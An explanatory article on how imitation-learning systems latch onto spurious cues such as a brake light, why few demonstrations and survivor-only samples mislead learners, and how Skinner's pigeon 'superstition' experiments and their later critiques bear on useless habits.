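# How learners that imitate a few expert demonstrations copy superstitions instead of the causes of success

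## What does it mean to imitate the wrong thing?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from examples of an expert at work, instead of from rewards or hand-written rules. Engineers use it to train robot arms, self-driving cars and game characters, because people can often do such tasks more easily than they can describe them. But an example shows what the expert did and not why, so a program can learn the wrong part of it. Psychologists have studied related faults in animals and people since the 1940s, and have called some of them superstition.

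### The driver and the brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the fault with a car. Two neural networks of the same design learn from recordings of a human driver. One receives the view through the windscreen together with the dashboard, and the other receives the same picture with the dashboard masked. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver presses the brake. Both networks reproduce the driver's decisions well on the recordings. On the road, the network without the dashboard drives well, but the network with the dashboard drives badly because it brakes only when the brake light is already on. The car is an illustration, but the paper also reports experiments on simulated control tasks and video games in which extra information similarly worsened performance.

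Each recording of the driver is a demonstration: a run of the task, stored as a sequence of observations and actions. What each network learns is a policy, a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. The training method is behavioural cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, sets out the steps. The program cuts the demonstrations into single pairs of state *s* and action *a*, shuffles them, and compares the policy's output for each state with what the expert did. It then adjusts the policy's parameters, a little at a time, to reduce the average penalty

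(1/M) Σ ℓ(a, π(s)),

where M is the number of pairs, π is the policy and ℓ measures the disagreement. For a choice such as braking or not braking, the usual penalty is −ln of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action. This sum rewards agreement with the expert and nothing else. As *GABRIL* (2025), a proposal to guide training with records of where the expert looked, points out, behavioural cloning has no explicit mechanism that makes a policy rely on causal factors.

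The usual check on a trained policy is its held-out error, meaning its prediction error on expert data not used in training. The light-reading policy easily passes this check, as an invented example shows. Suppose the recording has ten frames a second, and once a minute the driver stops for a pedestrian and holds the brake for three seconds. The brake is then down in 30 of every 600 frames. The light in each frame reflects the driver's action one frame earlier, so it comes on and goes off one frame late. The rule "brake when the light is on" therefore gets two frames a minute wrong, an error of a third of one per cent. A policy that watches the road but reacts to each pedestrian three tenths of a second after the driver did gets three frames a minute wrong, so its held-out error is higher than the light-reading policy's.

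The ranking reverses in a rollout, where the policy acts for itself and its actions affect what it sees next. The car sets off with the light off, and a pedestrian steps out. The policy does not brake because the light is off, so the light stays off and the same thing happens in every later frame. In the recordings the driver corrected this error within a tenth of a second, but in a rollout nobody does, so the car never stops. One of the two frames the policy got wrong was the one in which braking has to begin.

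The situations in the training data differ from those the learner meets when it acts, which researchers call covariate shift. The demonstrations show a pedestrian ahead with the brake light off for only one frame per stop, but the learner encounters this in every frame of the rollout. Covariate shift also has more ordinary causes. Santana's list includes sensor noise, unpredictable surroundings and a policy too simple to match the expert. Any of these can push the learner slightly off the expert's path into states the demonstrations cover less well, where it makes more mistakes and drifts further.

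In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) restate a known bound on how many errors an imitating policy can make. If a policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of decisions over T steps, and its errors do not affect later observations, it should make about Tε errors. If they do affect later observations, the worst case grows as T²ε. For the invented minute of driving, which has 600 decisions, the first figure is 2 and the second is 1,200. Because the second figure exceeds the number of decisions, a low held-out error guarantees nothing in this example. This is a worst case, and Spencer and colleagues add that practitioners have often found behavioural cloning effective.

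### Three faults

An expert notices something and responds with an action that produces the result they wanted. A learner who sees only the performance can be wrong about which actions produced the result, what prompted them, or which result the expert wanted.

Skinner's *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948) mentions the bowler who keeps twisting arm and shoulder after releasing the ball, as if to steer it. A beginner who learns by watching this bowler may well learn to twist too. The twist is a superfluous action, meaning something the expert does that has no effect on the outcome. Here the learner copies the expert's own superstition, but human demonstrators also hesitate, overshoot turns and move jerkily, as Santana notes, and a perfect imitator reproduces all of it. Behavioural cloning assumes that the expert acts optimally, so it gives the learner no basis for leaving out any of these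 behaviours.

An apprentice baker can learn a useful action but the wrong cue for it. The baker takes the loaves out when the crust turns brown, which on most mornings is when the church bell rings. The apprentice learns to take them out at the bell. If someone turns up the oven, the crust browns before the bell rings, and the apprentice takes the loaves out too late.

A new waiter can mistake the goal. The head waiter refills water glasses as they empty because guests like to feel looked after. The new waiter concludes that the goal is to keep glasses full, so he leans across a quarreling couple to top one up. The two waiters behave alike on a quiet evening, but the harder the new one works to keep glasses full, the worse the service gets.

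The baker, the head waiter and the driver did nothing wrong. The driver braked only for good reasons, but in the recording the light was still on at almost exactly the times the driver was braking. A better expert would therefore help with the bowler's twist but do little about the other two faults.

The faults also differ in how they can be detected. A beginner who copies the twist matches the bowler exactly and may bowl just as well, so comparing the two will not expose the error. Somebody has to leave the twist out and see whether the score changes. The apprentice departs from the baker only when the bell and the crust no longer coincide. The waiter's fault is harder to identify, because a waiter who had merely tied pouring to the sight of a half-empty glass, with no goal in mind, would lean across the same couple. If the jug ran dry, though, only the waiter with the goal would look for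 another bottle. Behavioural cloning fits no explicit goal, so in machine learning the waiter's fault mostly concerns reward learning, where a program infers from demonstrations what the expert was trying to achieve and then pursues it.

### Seeing the light and setting the light

The bowler's mistake is about the causes of success, while the apprentice's is about the causes of the expert's action. De Haan and colleagues use "cause" in the apprentice's sense. They divide an observation into components. An unknown subset of these, the causes, influences what the expert does, and the rest are nuisance variables. A nuisance correlate is a feature that predicts the expert's action in the demonstrations without causing it. For example, the pedestrian is a cause of braking, and the brake light is a nuisance correlate.

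The light predicts the brake because both depend on what happened a moment earlier. The driver braked for a pedestrian, which switched the light on, and keeps braking because the pedestrian is still in the road. Statisticians call such a shared influence a confounder. *Probabilistic Causation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the textbook example, taken from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. A fall in air pressure lowers the mercury in a barometer and then brings a storm, so the barometer predicts the storm without causing it.

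Prediction and causation involve different probabilities. P(brake | light on) is the share of recorded frames with the light on in which the driver is braking. In the invented minute, that is 29 frames out of 30, or 97 per cent. With the light off, it is 1 frame out of 570, about 0.2 per cent. P(brake | do(light on)) is the probability of braking under an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside to see what changes. Suppose a mechanic wires the bulb to a separate switch and turns it on at moments unrelated to the pedals. The driver, who is watching the road, brakes as often as before, in 30 frames out of 600, so the probability is 5 per cent for both do(light on) and do(light off). The light therefore does not affect braking, even though it predicts braking almost perfectly in the recorded frames.

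The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains why observing a variable's value differs from setting it. A value that arose in the normal way carries information about its causes and their other effects. An intervention overrides those causes, so the value no longer carries that information. On a causal diagram, one represents the intervention by deleting the arrows that lead into the variable. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) wrongly gives the probability of rain as zero after someone sets a barometer to "low" by hand. The probability should be the ordinary rate of rain, as it would have been had nobody touched the instrument.

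Behavioural cloning estimates the observational probability from recordings. During a rollout, the policy needs the interventional probability, P(action | do(observation)), because its own actions now determine whether the light is on. De Haan and colleagues argue that any shift in what the learner sees can be modelled as an intervention on the observation, so a policy that estimates this probability correctly is robust to such shifts. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) sets much the same requirement, that the learner infer what the expert would do if someone intervened and placed them in a given state.

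*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example of a related failure. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal odds. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. A learner studies records of many such rounds but never sees what the expert was told. In these records every opened box contains the prize, so P(prize | box 1 opened) is 1, and the same holds for box 2. When the learner then picks box 1 at random, it treats the choice as though the expert had made it and predicts the prize with certainty. The correct probability, P(prize | do(open box 1)), is one half, because the learner chose without knowing where the prize was, so its choice is not evidence about the boxes. Similarly, the brake light is evidence that the driver has seen something only while the driver controls it. Once the policy controls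 the light, it shows only what the policy did a moment ago.

The learner in the box game cannot see what the expert knew, but the car's camera does show the pedestrian. Spencer and colleagues object that when the learner observes everything relevant, nothing is confounded, because P(action | observation) and P(action | do(observation)) are equal. With unlimited data covering every situation and a policy flexible enough to match the expert, behavioural cloning would recover the expert's rule. They therefore regard the brake-light fault as covariate shift driven by feedback, which arises because data are finite or the policy is too limited.

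The mathematics supports Spencer and colleagues. The gap between 97 and 5 per cent comes from looking at the light alone. When a pedestrian is in the road, the driver always brakes, whether the light is on or off and whoever switched it. A policy with perfect sight would make no errors if it relied on the pedestrian and two a minute if it relied on the light, so with enough recordings those two frames would teach it to rely on the pedestrian. Recordings are always limited, however, and Spencer and colleagues also grant that a confounder hidden from the learner would do harm however much data there was. The problem persists despite the dispute over its name. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, mention both labels and call the whole family "a standing hazard" of imitation learning.

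### What "superstition" means when a machine has it

In everyday use, a superstition is a belief. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* takes this view, holding that superstitions are primarily beliefs and need not show in behaviour at any given moment. Skinner used the word more modestly, to describe behaviour. He wrote that his pigeon "behaves as if" its movements brought the food, which leaves open what, if anything, the bird thought.

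Even in people, superstitious action and superstitious belief can vary separately. *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy* describes earlier research in which volunteers did a task with illusory links between their actions and a reward. Those who scored high on magical ideation, a readiness to accept magical kinds of influence, performed about as many superstitious actions as those who scored low, but they held more superstitious beliefs and tested fewer hypotheses.

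The word "superstitious" applies to a machine only in Skinner's sense. Calling the light-reading policy superstitious means that it acts as if the light were a reason to brake, and implies nothing about belief. Anyone can check this by switching the light on and off. The policy still differs from Skinner's pigeon, because food strengthened the bird's habit, while a cloned policy receives no reward and would copy the driver just as closely if every recorded trip had ended in a crash.

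## Why can a few demonstrations not separate causes from coincidences?

The brake light came on whenever the driver braked because the pedal switches it on. Other features match an expert's choices only by chance, and a small set of demonstrations usually contains some of them. A learner that only compares features with choices cannot tell these coincidences from causes.

### How often something matches by luck

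Suppose a warehouse worker puts parcels with a "fragile" sticker on the left belt and the rest on the right belt. About half the parcels have stickers. A learner watches without knowing that the sticker matters. It also sees k irrelevant features, such as whether the tape is brown, the barcode is crooked or the radio is playing. Assume that a separate fair coin toss decides each of these features for every parcel.

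An irrelevant feature agrees with the worker's choice on one parcel with probability 1/2, and on n parcels in a row with probability 2⁻ⁿ. All k features fail to do so with probability (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ. The chance that at least one of them matches every time is therefore

1 − (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)ᵏ.

| Parcels watched (n) | 100 irrelevant features | 10,000 irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | over 99.99% |
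| 10 | 9% | 99.99% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.9% |

After five parcels, an average of about three of the 100 irrelevant features still fit perfectly. A learner that picked at random among all the features that fit would choose the sticker 30 per cent of the time after five parcels and 95 per cent of the time after ten.

A picture of just 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features if each pixel value counts as one. Combinations add more, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs, and whether the two features in a pair agree is again a fair coin toss. Each new parcel halves the expected number of false matches, so a hundredfold increase in features requires only about seven more parcels. To bring the chance of a false match below 5 per cent, the learner needs 11 parcels if there are 100 features and 18 if there are 10,000.

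Real features are not independent fair coin flips. Neighbouring pixels change together, so a picture holds fewer separate features than pixels, which makes false matches rarer. False matches are more likely when the demonstrator makes one choice much more often than the other. If the worker sends 18 of 20 parcels to the left, and each of the 100 irrelevant features is present nine times in ten, the chance that at least one feature matches the worker's choices perfectly rises from 0.01 per cent to 14 per cent. Emergency braking is similarly lopsided because drivers seldom do it, so an hour of uneventful driving adds little evidence about what prompts it.

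### A thousand frames of one parcel

Behavioural cloning treats each video frame as a training example. A camera running at 30 frames a second records a thousand frames in about half a minute, so five parcels can yield five thousand examples. But the tape on each parcel stays the same colour throughout, so those frames contain only five independent observations of tape colour. If either colour is equally likely on each parcel, the tape matches the worker's choice all five times by chance with probability 1/32. Someone who treated every frame as independent would calculate a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰ and wrongly rule out coincidence.

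Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several members of one household. For n groups of m observations each, in which any two observations from the same group have correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent observations that would estimate an average equally well:

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

For five parcels with a thousand frames each, this comes to 5 if ρ is 1, about 10 if ρ is 0.5, and about 50 if ρ is 0.1.

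Features that drift slowly can also mislead the learner. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* (Denrell, Fang and Liu, 2014) describes random walks, in which each step adds a random amount, up or down, to the previous value. Over ten steps, a walk is most likely to spend all its time on one side of its starting point and least likely to divide its time equally between the two. It stays on one side throughout about 35 per cent of the time, whereas ten independent coin tosses all land the same way only 0.2 per cent of the time. If the daylight in the warehouse drifts like this, it may well stay brighter than it started for the whole time one parcel is being handled. The learner then has a long run of frames in which "brighter than at the start" coincides with "move left".

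Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, trained a robot on 200 video recordings that averaged 2,000 frames each. That makes about 400,000 frames, but at most 200 independent samples of anything that stays fixed during a recording. If the same wall is behind the robot in every recording, there is only one sample of walls. The extra frames do help the robot learn about things that change within a recording, such as how to close a gripper around an object as it gets nearer.

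### When the sample contains only successes

A learner that has found what prompts an expert's actions may still not know which actions help. To find out, it needs to see failures as well as successes. Suppose 100 actors audition, many of them perform a small ritual before going on stage, and 20 get a part.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performed the ritual | 18 | 72 | 20% |
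| Did not | 2 | 8 | 20% |

An actor's chance of success is 20 per cent with or without the ritual, and 90 per cent of both successful and unsuccessful actors perform it. Anyone who interviews only the successful actors will learn that most of them perform the ritual, and may wrongly conclude that it helps.

The usual measure of such a relationship is the contingency between action and outcome:

ΔP = P(success | action) − P(success | no action).

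For the ritual, ΔP is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0. The successes alone are not enough to calculate ΔP, because each of its two probabilities also depends on how many people failed. With the same 18 successful actors who performed the ritual and the same 2 who did not, ΔP could be very different. If 8 of the 80 unsuccessful actors had performed the ritual, the success rates would be 69 per cent with it and 3 per cent without it, and ΔP would be +0.67. If all 80 had performed it, the rates would be 18 per cent with it and 100 per cent without it, and ΔP would be −0.82. The interviews with the successful actors would be identical in every case.

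The interviewer only needs to know how common the ritual is among all actors to tell whether ΔP is positive or negative. ΔP is positive if successful actors perform the ritual more often than actors in general, and negative if they perform it less often.

Krakovsky (2004) reports that Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, illustrates the point to students with a deliberately silly example: all successful executives brush their teeth. Including unsuccessful executives in the sample would show that they brush theirs too. But if everybody did, even a complete sample would leave ΔP undefined, because P(success | no action) could not be calculated without people who don't brush. A beginner watching a bowler who twists on every throw has the same problem. Recordings of the bad throws would not help, because the bowler twists in those too.

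Even with the relevant cases in front of them, people can misjudge whether one event depends on another. *When is a causal illusion an illusion?* tested how well people can tell whether their own responses cause events such as gaining points. Only about half of the 371 participants were right more than 70 per cent of the time in every type of trial.

### How survivors make risk look good

The ritual is equally common among successful and unsuccessful actors. Selection can also create a difference among survivors that does not exist in the whole population. Denrell (2003) argues in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* that people who study existing companies see a biased sample, because many failed companies have disappeared. Risky practices that do nothing for average performance can then seem to improve it.

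Denrell, Fang and Liu state the model behind this. A firm's performance is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean u and standard deviation σ, and the firm survives only if the draw exceeds a threshold c. The average performance of the survivors is

u + σ φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (c − u)/σ,

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. This average rises with σ. Firms with a large spread have more very good and more very bad results, and the threshold removes the bad ones.

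Suppose the performance of 1,000 cautious firms has a standard deviation of 1, and that of 1,000 risky firms has a standard deviation of 2. Both groups average 0, and a firm closes if its performance falls below −1. About 841 cautious firms survive, with an average of 0.29, and about 691 risky firms survive, with an average of 1.02. An observer who sees only the survivors will conclude that taking risks improves performance. A cautious firm that acts on this conclusion will gain nothing on average, and its chance of closing will rise from 16 to 31 per cent.

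Denrell came to the idea at a seminar about people who had founded several companies. According to Krakovsky, the speaker praised their persistence and their ability to win support for projects that others doubted. Denrell thought that a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly. Denrell also thinks missing data is only part of the problem, because people call the same conduct visionary when it works and reckless when it doesn't.

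An engineer who discards failed recordings applies a similar threshold to demonstrations. Suppose one operator grabs cups quickly and drops a third of them, while another picks them up slowly and drops none. After the engineer discards the drops, the fast operator's recordings look just as reliable as the slow operator's. Even a complete sample can mislead if some of its successes were lucky near-misses. *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Liu and De Rond, 2016) gives the loss of the space shuttle Columbia as an example of what can happen when people count near-misses as successes.

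Ordinary sources of information also under-report failure. *The Failure Gap* (2026) describes a scan of 2.4 million news articles, along with social media and online reviews, that found this in every domain. Glowing reviews of the painkiller Advil lowered readers' estimates of how often it does not work from 30 to 7 per cent. The actual figure was 52 per cent.

### Why the best performer may be a poor model

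Even with the failures restored to the sample, the top performer may not be the best one to copy. In 2012 Denrell and Chengwei Liu published two models in which the top performer is not the most skilled on average. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains both. In both models, each imaginary performer has a level of skill, and middling levels are much more common than high ones.

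In one model, performers go through repeated trials, and each success makes the next more likely. More successes indicate more skill when this effect is weak, but when it is strong, the performers with the most successes are less skilled on average than those with somewhat fewer. The effect adds little for very skilled performers, who succeed nearly every time anyway. But it can lift a moderately skilled performer with a lucky start to the same level, and moderately skilled performers are far more common. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, add that performers in the model differ more in how strongly early luck improves their later chances than in skill, so the very top performers are mostly those who got the strongest boost.

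The other model adds random noise to performance. An invented example shows how noise can make a higher score a sign of lower skill. Half of the performers are steady and half are erratic, and skill is normally distributed in both halves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A performer's score is skill plus luck, and luck has a standard deviation of 0.5 for steady performers and 5 for erratic ones. Someone who scores 2 then has an expected skill of 0.84, but someone who scores 4 has an expected skill of only 0.18. Steady performers so rarely reach 4 that 99 per cent of the people with that score are erratic, and their scores depend mostly on luck. The reversal depends on the mixture of steady and erratic performers. If everybody's luck had the same normal distribution, a higher score would always mean a higher expected skill.

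Liu and Tsay report a similar pattern in real data on 8,297 acts in the main American singles chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 averaged a position between 40 and 45 at best with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted results with their next single. However, chart position is a poor measure of talent because promotion and fashion also affect it.

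A 2023 Swedish study measured ability separately from success. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol linked the earnings of 59,000 men to the cognitive tests they had taken for military service. According to Oikofuge, average scores rose with earnings up to about 600,000 kronor a year, then levelled off and dipped slightly at the top. This supports the claim that extreme success is uninformative about ability more than the claim that the most successful people are less able. The study also covers only men in one country, and only cognitive ability.

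Copying the successful can still be sensible. Liu and Tsay note that the most successful are often better as well as luckier than the rest, and that imperfect copying leads people to try new things. But a habit's presence in the top performer is weak evidence that it causes success. Denrell, Fang and Liu describe a model by Strang and Macy in which performance is entirely random and firms imitate whichever firm did best. The best firm probably uses the most common practice because more firms use it, and imitation makes that practice even more common. Among the 100 actors, 90 perform the ritual, so if success were pure luck, there would be a 90 per cent chance that the most successful actor performed it.

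Selecting demonstrators more strictly does not reliably solve the problem. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed that the average skill of those who survive selection can rise at first and later fall, even when skill is unrelated to risk-taking. People who are good at a task also may not know what to pass on. In *Tips From the Top*, a series of experiments with 8,693 participants, advice from the best players of a game helped no more than advice from others. Recipients believed it had helped more, apparently because the best players gave more advice.

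### Coincidences and built-in correlations

If the warehouse radio happened to be playing for every fragile parcel among the first five, the sixth has an even chance of breaking the pattern. But suppose all the fragile parcels come from a glassmaker who uses brown tape, and no other sender does. Because of how parcels reach this warehouse, the tape will match the worker's choice however many parcels are filmed there. To tell whether the worker is responding to the tape or the fragility, someone has to film at another warehouse or put brown tape on something sturdy, such as a box of socks.

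ΔP can be misleading in the same way. If one drama school teaches both good acting and the ritual, which does nothing, actors who perform the ritual will still succeed more often than others. ΔP will then be positive however large the sample is, even if it includes failures.

Many correlations lie somewhere between the radio and the tape. If a feature agrees with the expert's choice with probability q in each independent demonstration, it agrees in all n demonstrations with probability qⁿ. For a pure coincidence q is 1/2, and the chance of agreement in all 20 demonstrations is about one in a million. With q = 0.99 the feature agrees throughout 20 demonstrations 82 per cent of the time and throughout 100 demonstrations 37 per cent of the time, but rarely throughout 500. With q = 1 it always agrees. A learner may rely on a feature even after a mismatch, because it minimises its average penalty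 and an occasional error adds little to that average. The brake light disagrees with the pedal in two frames a minute, so whether unlimited recordings would cure the fault is open to dispute.

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) works through a case with q = 1. A person teaches a robot arm to pick up a coffee cup, and in every demonstration a bowl stands in the same place beside it. Let c be the cup's position and b the bowl's, each measured so that b = c in every demonstration. The correct action is to reach for c. A linear policy reaches for w₁c + w₂b, so any of the infinitely many pairs of weights that add up to 1 reproduces the demonstrations perfectly. More demonstrations with the same arrangement won't rule out any of them.

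Dai and colleagues attribute this ambiguity to any correlation between the inputs, which is too strong. The ambiguity is complete only when one input is an exact linear function of the others. If the bowl's position relative to the cup varies a little, the data can determine both weights, but the robot needs many more demonstrations. Suppose the cup's position varies by 20 centimetres from one demonstration to the next, and the gap between cup and bowl varies by only 1 centimetre. If the teacher's movements are slightly shaky, the robot needs about 400 times as many demonstrations to learn the weight on the bowl as to learn the sum of the two weights equally precisely.

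When several features fit equally well, the learner's prior preferences decide among them. Bayes' rule makes this explicit for two explanations A and B of the same demonstrations D:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(D | A) / P(D | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

If both explanations fit perfectly, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the learner ends with the preference it started with. A new worker at the warehouse favours the sticker over the tape because the worker knows that people put stickers on parcels to be read. A neural network lacks that information unless earlier training supplied it, but its design and training method still favour some solutions over others. Tong and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Hermann and others, note that deep networks can favour a feature that is easy to extract over one that predicts the right action better.

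Such a preference can be arbitrary, as in the example of the cup and the bowl. A common way to choose among equally good linear solutions is to take the one with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. This gives 1/2 to the cup and 1/2 to the bowl, so if someone then moves the bowl 20 centimetres, the hand closes 10 centimetres from the cup. If the software records the bowl's position in units half as large, the bowl's numbers double. The smallest weights become 1/5 for the cup and 2/5 for the bowl, and the same move makes the hand miss by 16 centimetres. If the software doubles the cup's numbers instead, the hand misses by 4 centimetres.

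## How do useless habits form in a rewarded learner?

A robot that only watches a teacher reach for a cup never finds out what would happen if it reached for the bowl. A learner that acts for itself and collects rewards can find this out, but it can still pick up useless actions without an expert to copy. In 1948 the psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed an explanation after feeding pigeons at fixed intervals, whatever they were doing. Later experiments have cast doubt on much of his explanation.

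### Pigeons fed by a clock

Skinner kept pigeons hungry, at 75 per cent of their well-fed weight, and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. At regular intervals, often every 15 seconds, a food hopper swung into reach for five seconds. Psychologists call this a response-independent schedule, because the food comes whatever the animal does.

Six of the eight birds nevertheless developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of these movements had appeared to a noticeable degree before the regular feeding began.

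Skinner proposed that a bird happens to be doing something when the food hopper appears, and the food makes the bird more likely to repeat it. If the next meal comes soon enough, it will probably follow the same movement and strengthen it further. Psychologists now call this adventitious reinforcement, the strengthening of a behaviour because a reward happened to follow it.

On this account, habits should form most easily when the intervals between meals are short. Two seconds after a meal, pigeons are all near the hopper doing much the same thing, but after ten seconds they are in different parts of their cages, so a late meal is less likely to follow the same movement as the one before. A long wait also lets the bird repeat the movement many times without food, which weakens the habit. Skinner found 15 seconds very effective and a minute much less so. But one bird with an established habit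 kept it up at full strength when Skinner lengthened the interval to two minutes.

Another bird's habit began as a sharp turn of the head and grew over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left, which a device under the floor could record. When Skinner turned off the clock that controlled the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped. The hop came back when he resumed feeding. He then withheld food again until the hop disappeared. When feeding resumed this time, the bird walked about the cage instead, and the hop never returned. We would expect this if the habit depends on what the bird happens to be doing when food arrives.

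Fernandez and Lattal (2025), in *Pigeon in a Box*, point out that the only data in Skinner's 1948 paper are a record of one bird's steps. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, adds that Skinner did not report the number of sessions or how close in time each movement came to the food.

### How chance can fix a habit

A small model shows that the mechanism could work in principle. A learner repeatedly chooses between two useless actions, turning left with probability p and turning right otherwise. A reward is equally likely after either turn. Each reward makes the learner more likely to repeat what it has just done:

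- after a left turn, p rises by a(1 − p);
- after a right turn, p falls by ap.

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the learner changes with each reward. The expected change in p is

p × a(1 − p) − (1 − p) × ap = 0.

On average, then, the rewards favour neither turn, but an individual learner still comes to prefer one. Suppose p starts at 0.5 and a is 0.2. If the first reward follows a left turn, p rises to 0.6. The next reward is now more likely to follow a left turn too, and if it does, p rises to 0.68. As p approaches 1, the learner hardly ever turns right, so rewards seldom strengthen the right turn.

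The product p(1 − p) measures how undecided the learner is. It is 0.25 when p is one half and 0 when the learner always turns the same way. After one more reward its expected value is

(1 − a²) × p(1 − p).

With a = 0.2, indecision therefore shrinks by an average of 4 per cent per reward. After 100 rewards it averages 0.004, so at least nine learners in ten now each make one of the two turns more than 95 per cent of the time. About half of them turn left and half turn right, so the group average does not show the change.

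Because the expected change is zero, the probability that a learner ends up always turning left equals its starting value of p. If every bird started at 0.9, nine in ten would end up always turning left. Skinner's mechanism can therefore produce birds that behave alike if they started out alike, but it is very unlikely to make a bird replace something it does nearly all the time with something it hardly ever does.

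A little forgetting reproduces the effect of the interval between rewards. Suppose that p drifts back towards one half between rewards, closing 1 per cent of its remaining distance every 15 seconds, or about 4 per cent every minute. Learners then never settle completely. The variance of p across learners levels off at 66 per cent of its maximum when rewards come every 15 seconds, and at 32 per cent when they come every minute.

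### What the birds did, second by second

In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated Skinner's procedure with much closer observation. Four pigeons received food on a timer, every 12 seconds in some sessions and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in others. Two of these birds later had to earn their food, as did two new birds, by pecking a lit key. The first peck after 12 seconds brought the next meal. An observer pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of behaviour, such as preening and wing flapping, and the record showed how likely each one was in every second after a meal.

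Each bird came to divide the interval between meals into two parts. It first turned, flapped its wings, pecked the floor or did other things that Staddon and Simmelhag called interim activities. It then switched to a terminal response, which it continued until the food came. On the 12-second schedule, the switch came 6 to 8 seconds after a meal. The terminal response closely tracked the chance of food. On the irregular schedule, food never came between 13 and 21 seconds after a meal, and two birds made the terminal response slightly less during that period.

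All four birds eventually had the same terminal response, pecking at the wall around the hopper. Adventitious reinforcement does not explain how this response developed. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the hopper opening than on anything else, and they were also most often doing this when food arrived. The food should have strengthened this behaviour more than any other, but the birds abruptly stopped it and began to peck. One bird switched after seven sessions, or about 450 meals, having never pecked in the earlier sessions. Once a bird had started pecking, it did not change to another terminal response in the remaining 45 to 140 sessions. In the model, this would correspond to a learner that nearly always turned left suddenly switching permanently to the right.

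Staddon and Simmelhag thought that Pavlov's kind of conditioning explained most of this. A dog that regularly hears a bell before its food begins to salivate at the bell. In the pigeon's cage, the time since the last meal takes the place of the bell, and the response is pecking, which is how pigeons eat grain. The pattern hardly changed when the birds had to peck for their food, which also suggests that the timing of meals mattered more than what the birds did to get them. They acknowledged that this explanation was incomplete. It does not account for why the birds pecked at a wall, and pigeons in other laboratories had kept up different habits for long periods.

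### The same routine in nearly every bird

In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, Timberlake and Lucas (1985) ran nine experiments, most with four birds and a meal every 15 seconds. Nearly every bird developed the same routine. After eating, it often circled away from the hopper, then returned to the hopper wall, where it stepped from side to side, bobbed its head and bumped the wall with its breast. Skinner had described almost all of these movements, but as separate habits of different birds. In the first experiment, the behaviour at the wall appeared within two sessions.

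Four of the experiments tested whether chance pairings were responsible.

| Change to the procedure | Expected result if chance pairings shape the habit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two birds learned to peck and two to turn before the clock started | The trained movement persists | It soon gave way to the wall routine |
| No food for 12 sessions, then the clock again | Some birds acquire new habits | The wall routine returned |
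| Food came sooner if the bird stayed at the wall | The birds spend more of their time there | No consistent increase |
| No food if the bird was at the wall | The wall routine does not develop | All four birds developed it, and three later did less of it |

The first of these results is the most damaging to Skinner. The birds began with a strong habit that had just been earning them food, so chance pairings could easily have maintained it. However, there were only four birds, trained for only three days. The second result is weaker evidence than Timberlake and Lucas suggest. They treat it as contradicting Skinner, but Skinner's hopping bird also went back to its old habit after the first period without food, and changed only after the second. The last result shows that consequences had some effect, but the birds that left the wall began circling or standing still to one side, which the researchers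 had already seen other birds do.

Timberlake and Lucas also found little support for the idea that pigeons treat the passage of time as if it were grain. Their birds rarely pecked. When the researchers continued for 50 sessions, two of four birds eventually pecked, in about a fifth of the observations. In another breed, one of four birds pecked persistently.

Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food sets off the routines a species normally uses to find food, and that the surroundings determine which parts of the routine appear. In their final experiment, they moved the food hopper from the wall to the middle of the floor. Two of the four birds then circled it with their heads down, as pigeons do when they search for scattered seed. A third mostly stepped and bobbed along a side wall, and the fourth did some of each. Pigeons that receive water instead of food do not circle away after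 drinking. This fits their conclusion, because water, unlike seed, usually stays in one place. They had no equally clear explanation for the wall routine, though they noted that it resembles the way young pigeons beg for food.

Comparisons between species support the same conclusion. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) describes an experiment in which ring-necked doves, close relatives of pigeons, behaved much as pigeons do when food came on a timer. Chickens scratched and pecked at the floor, as wild chickens do when foraging.

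### Can chance pairings keep a habit going?

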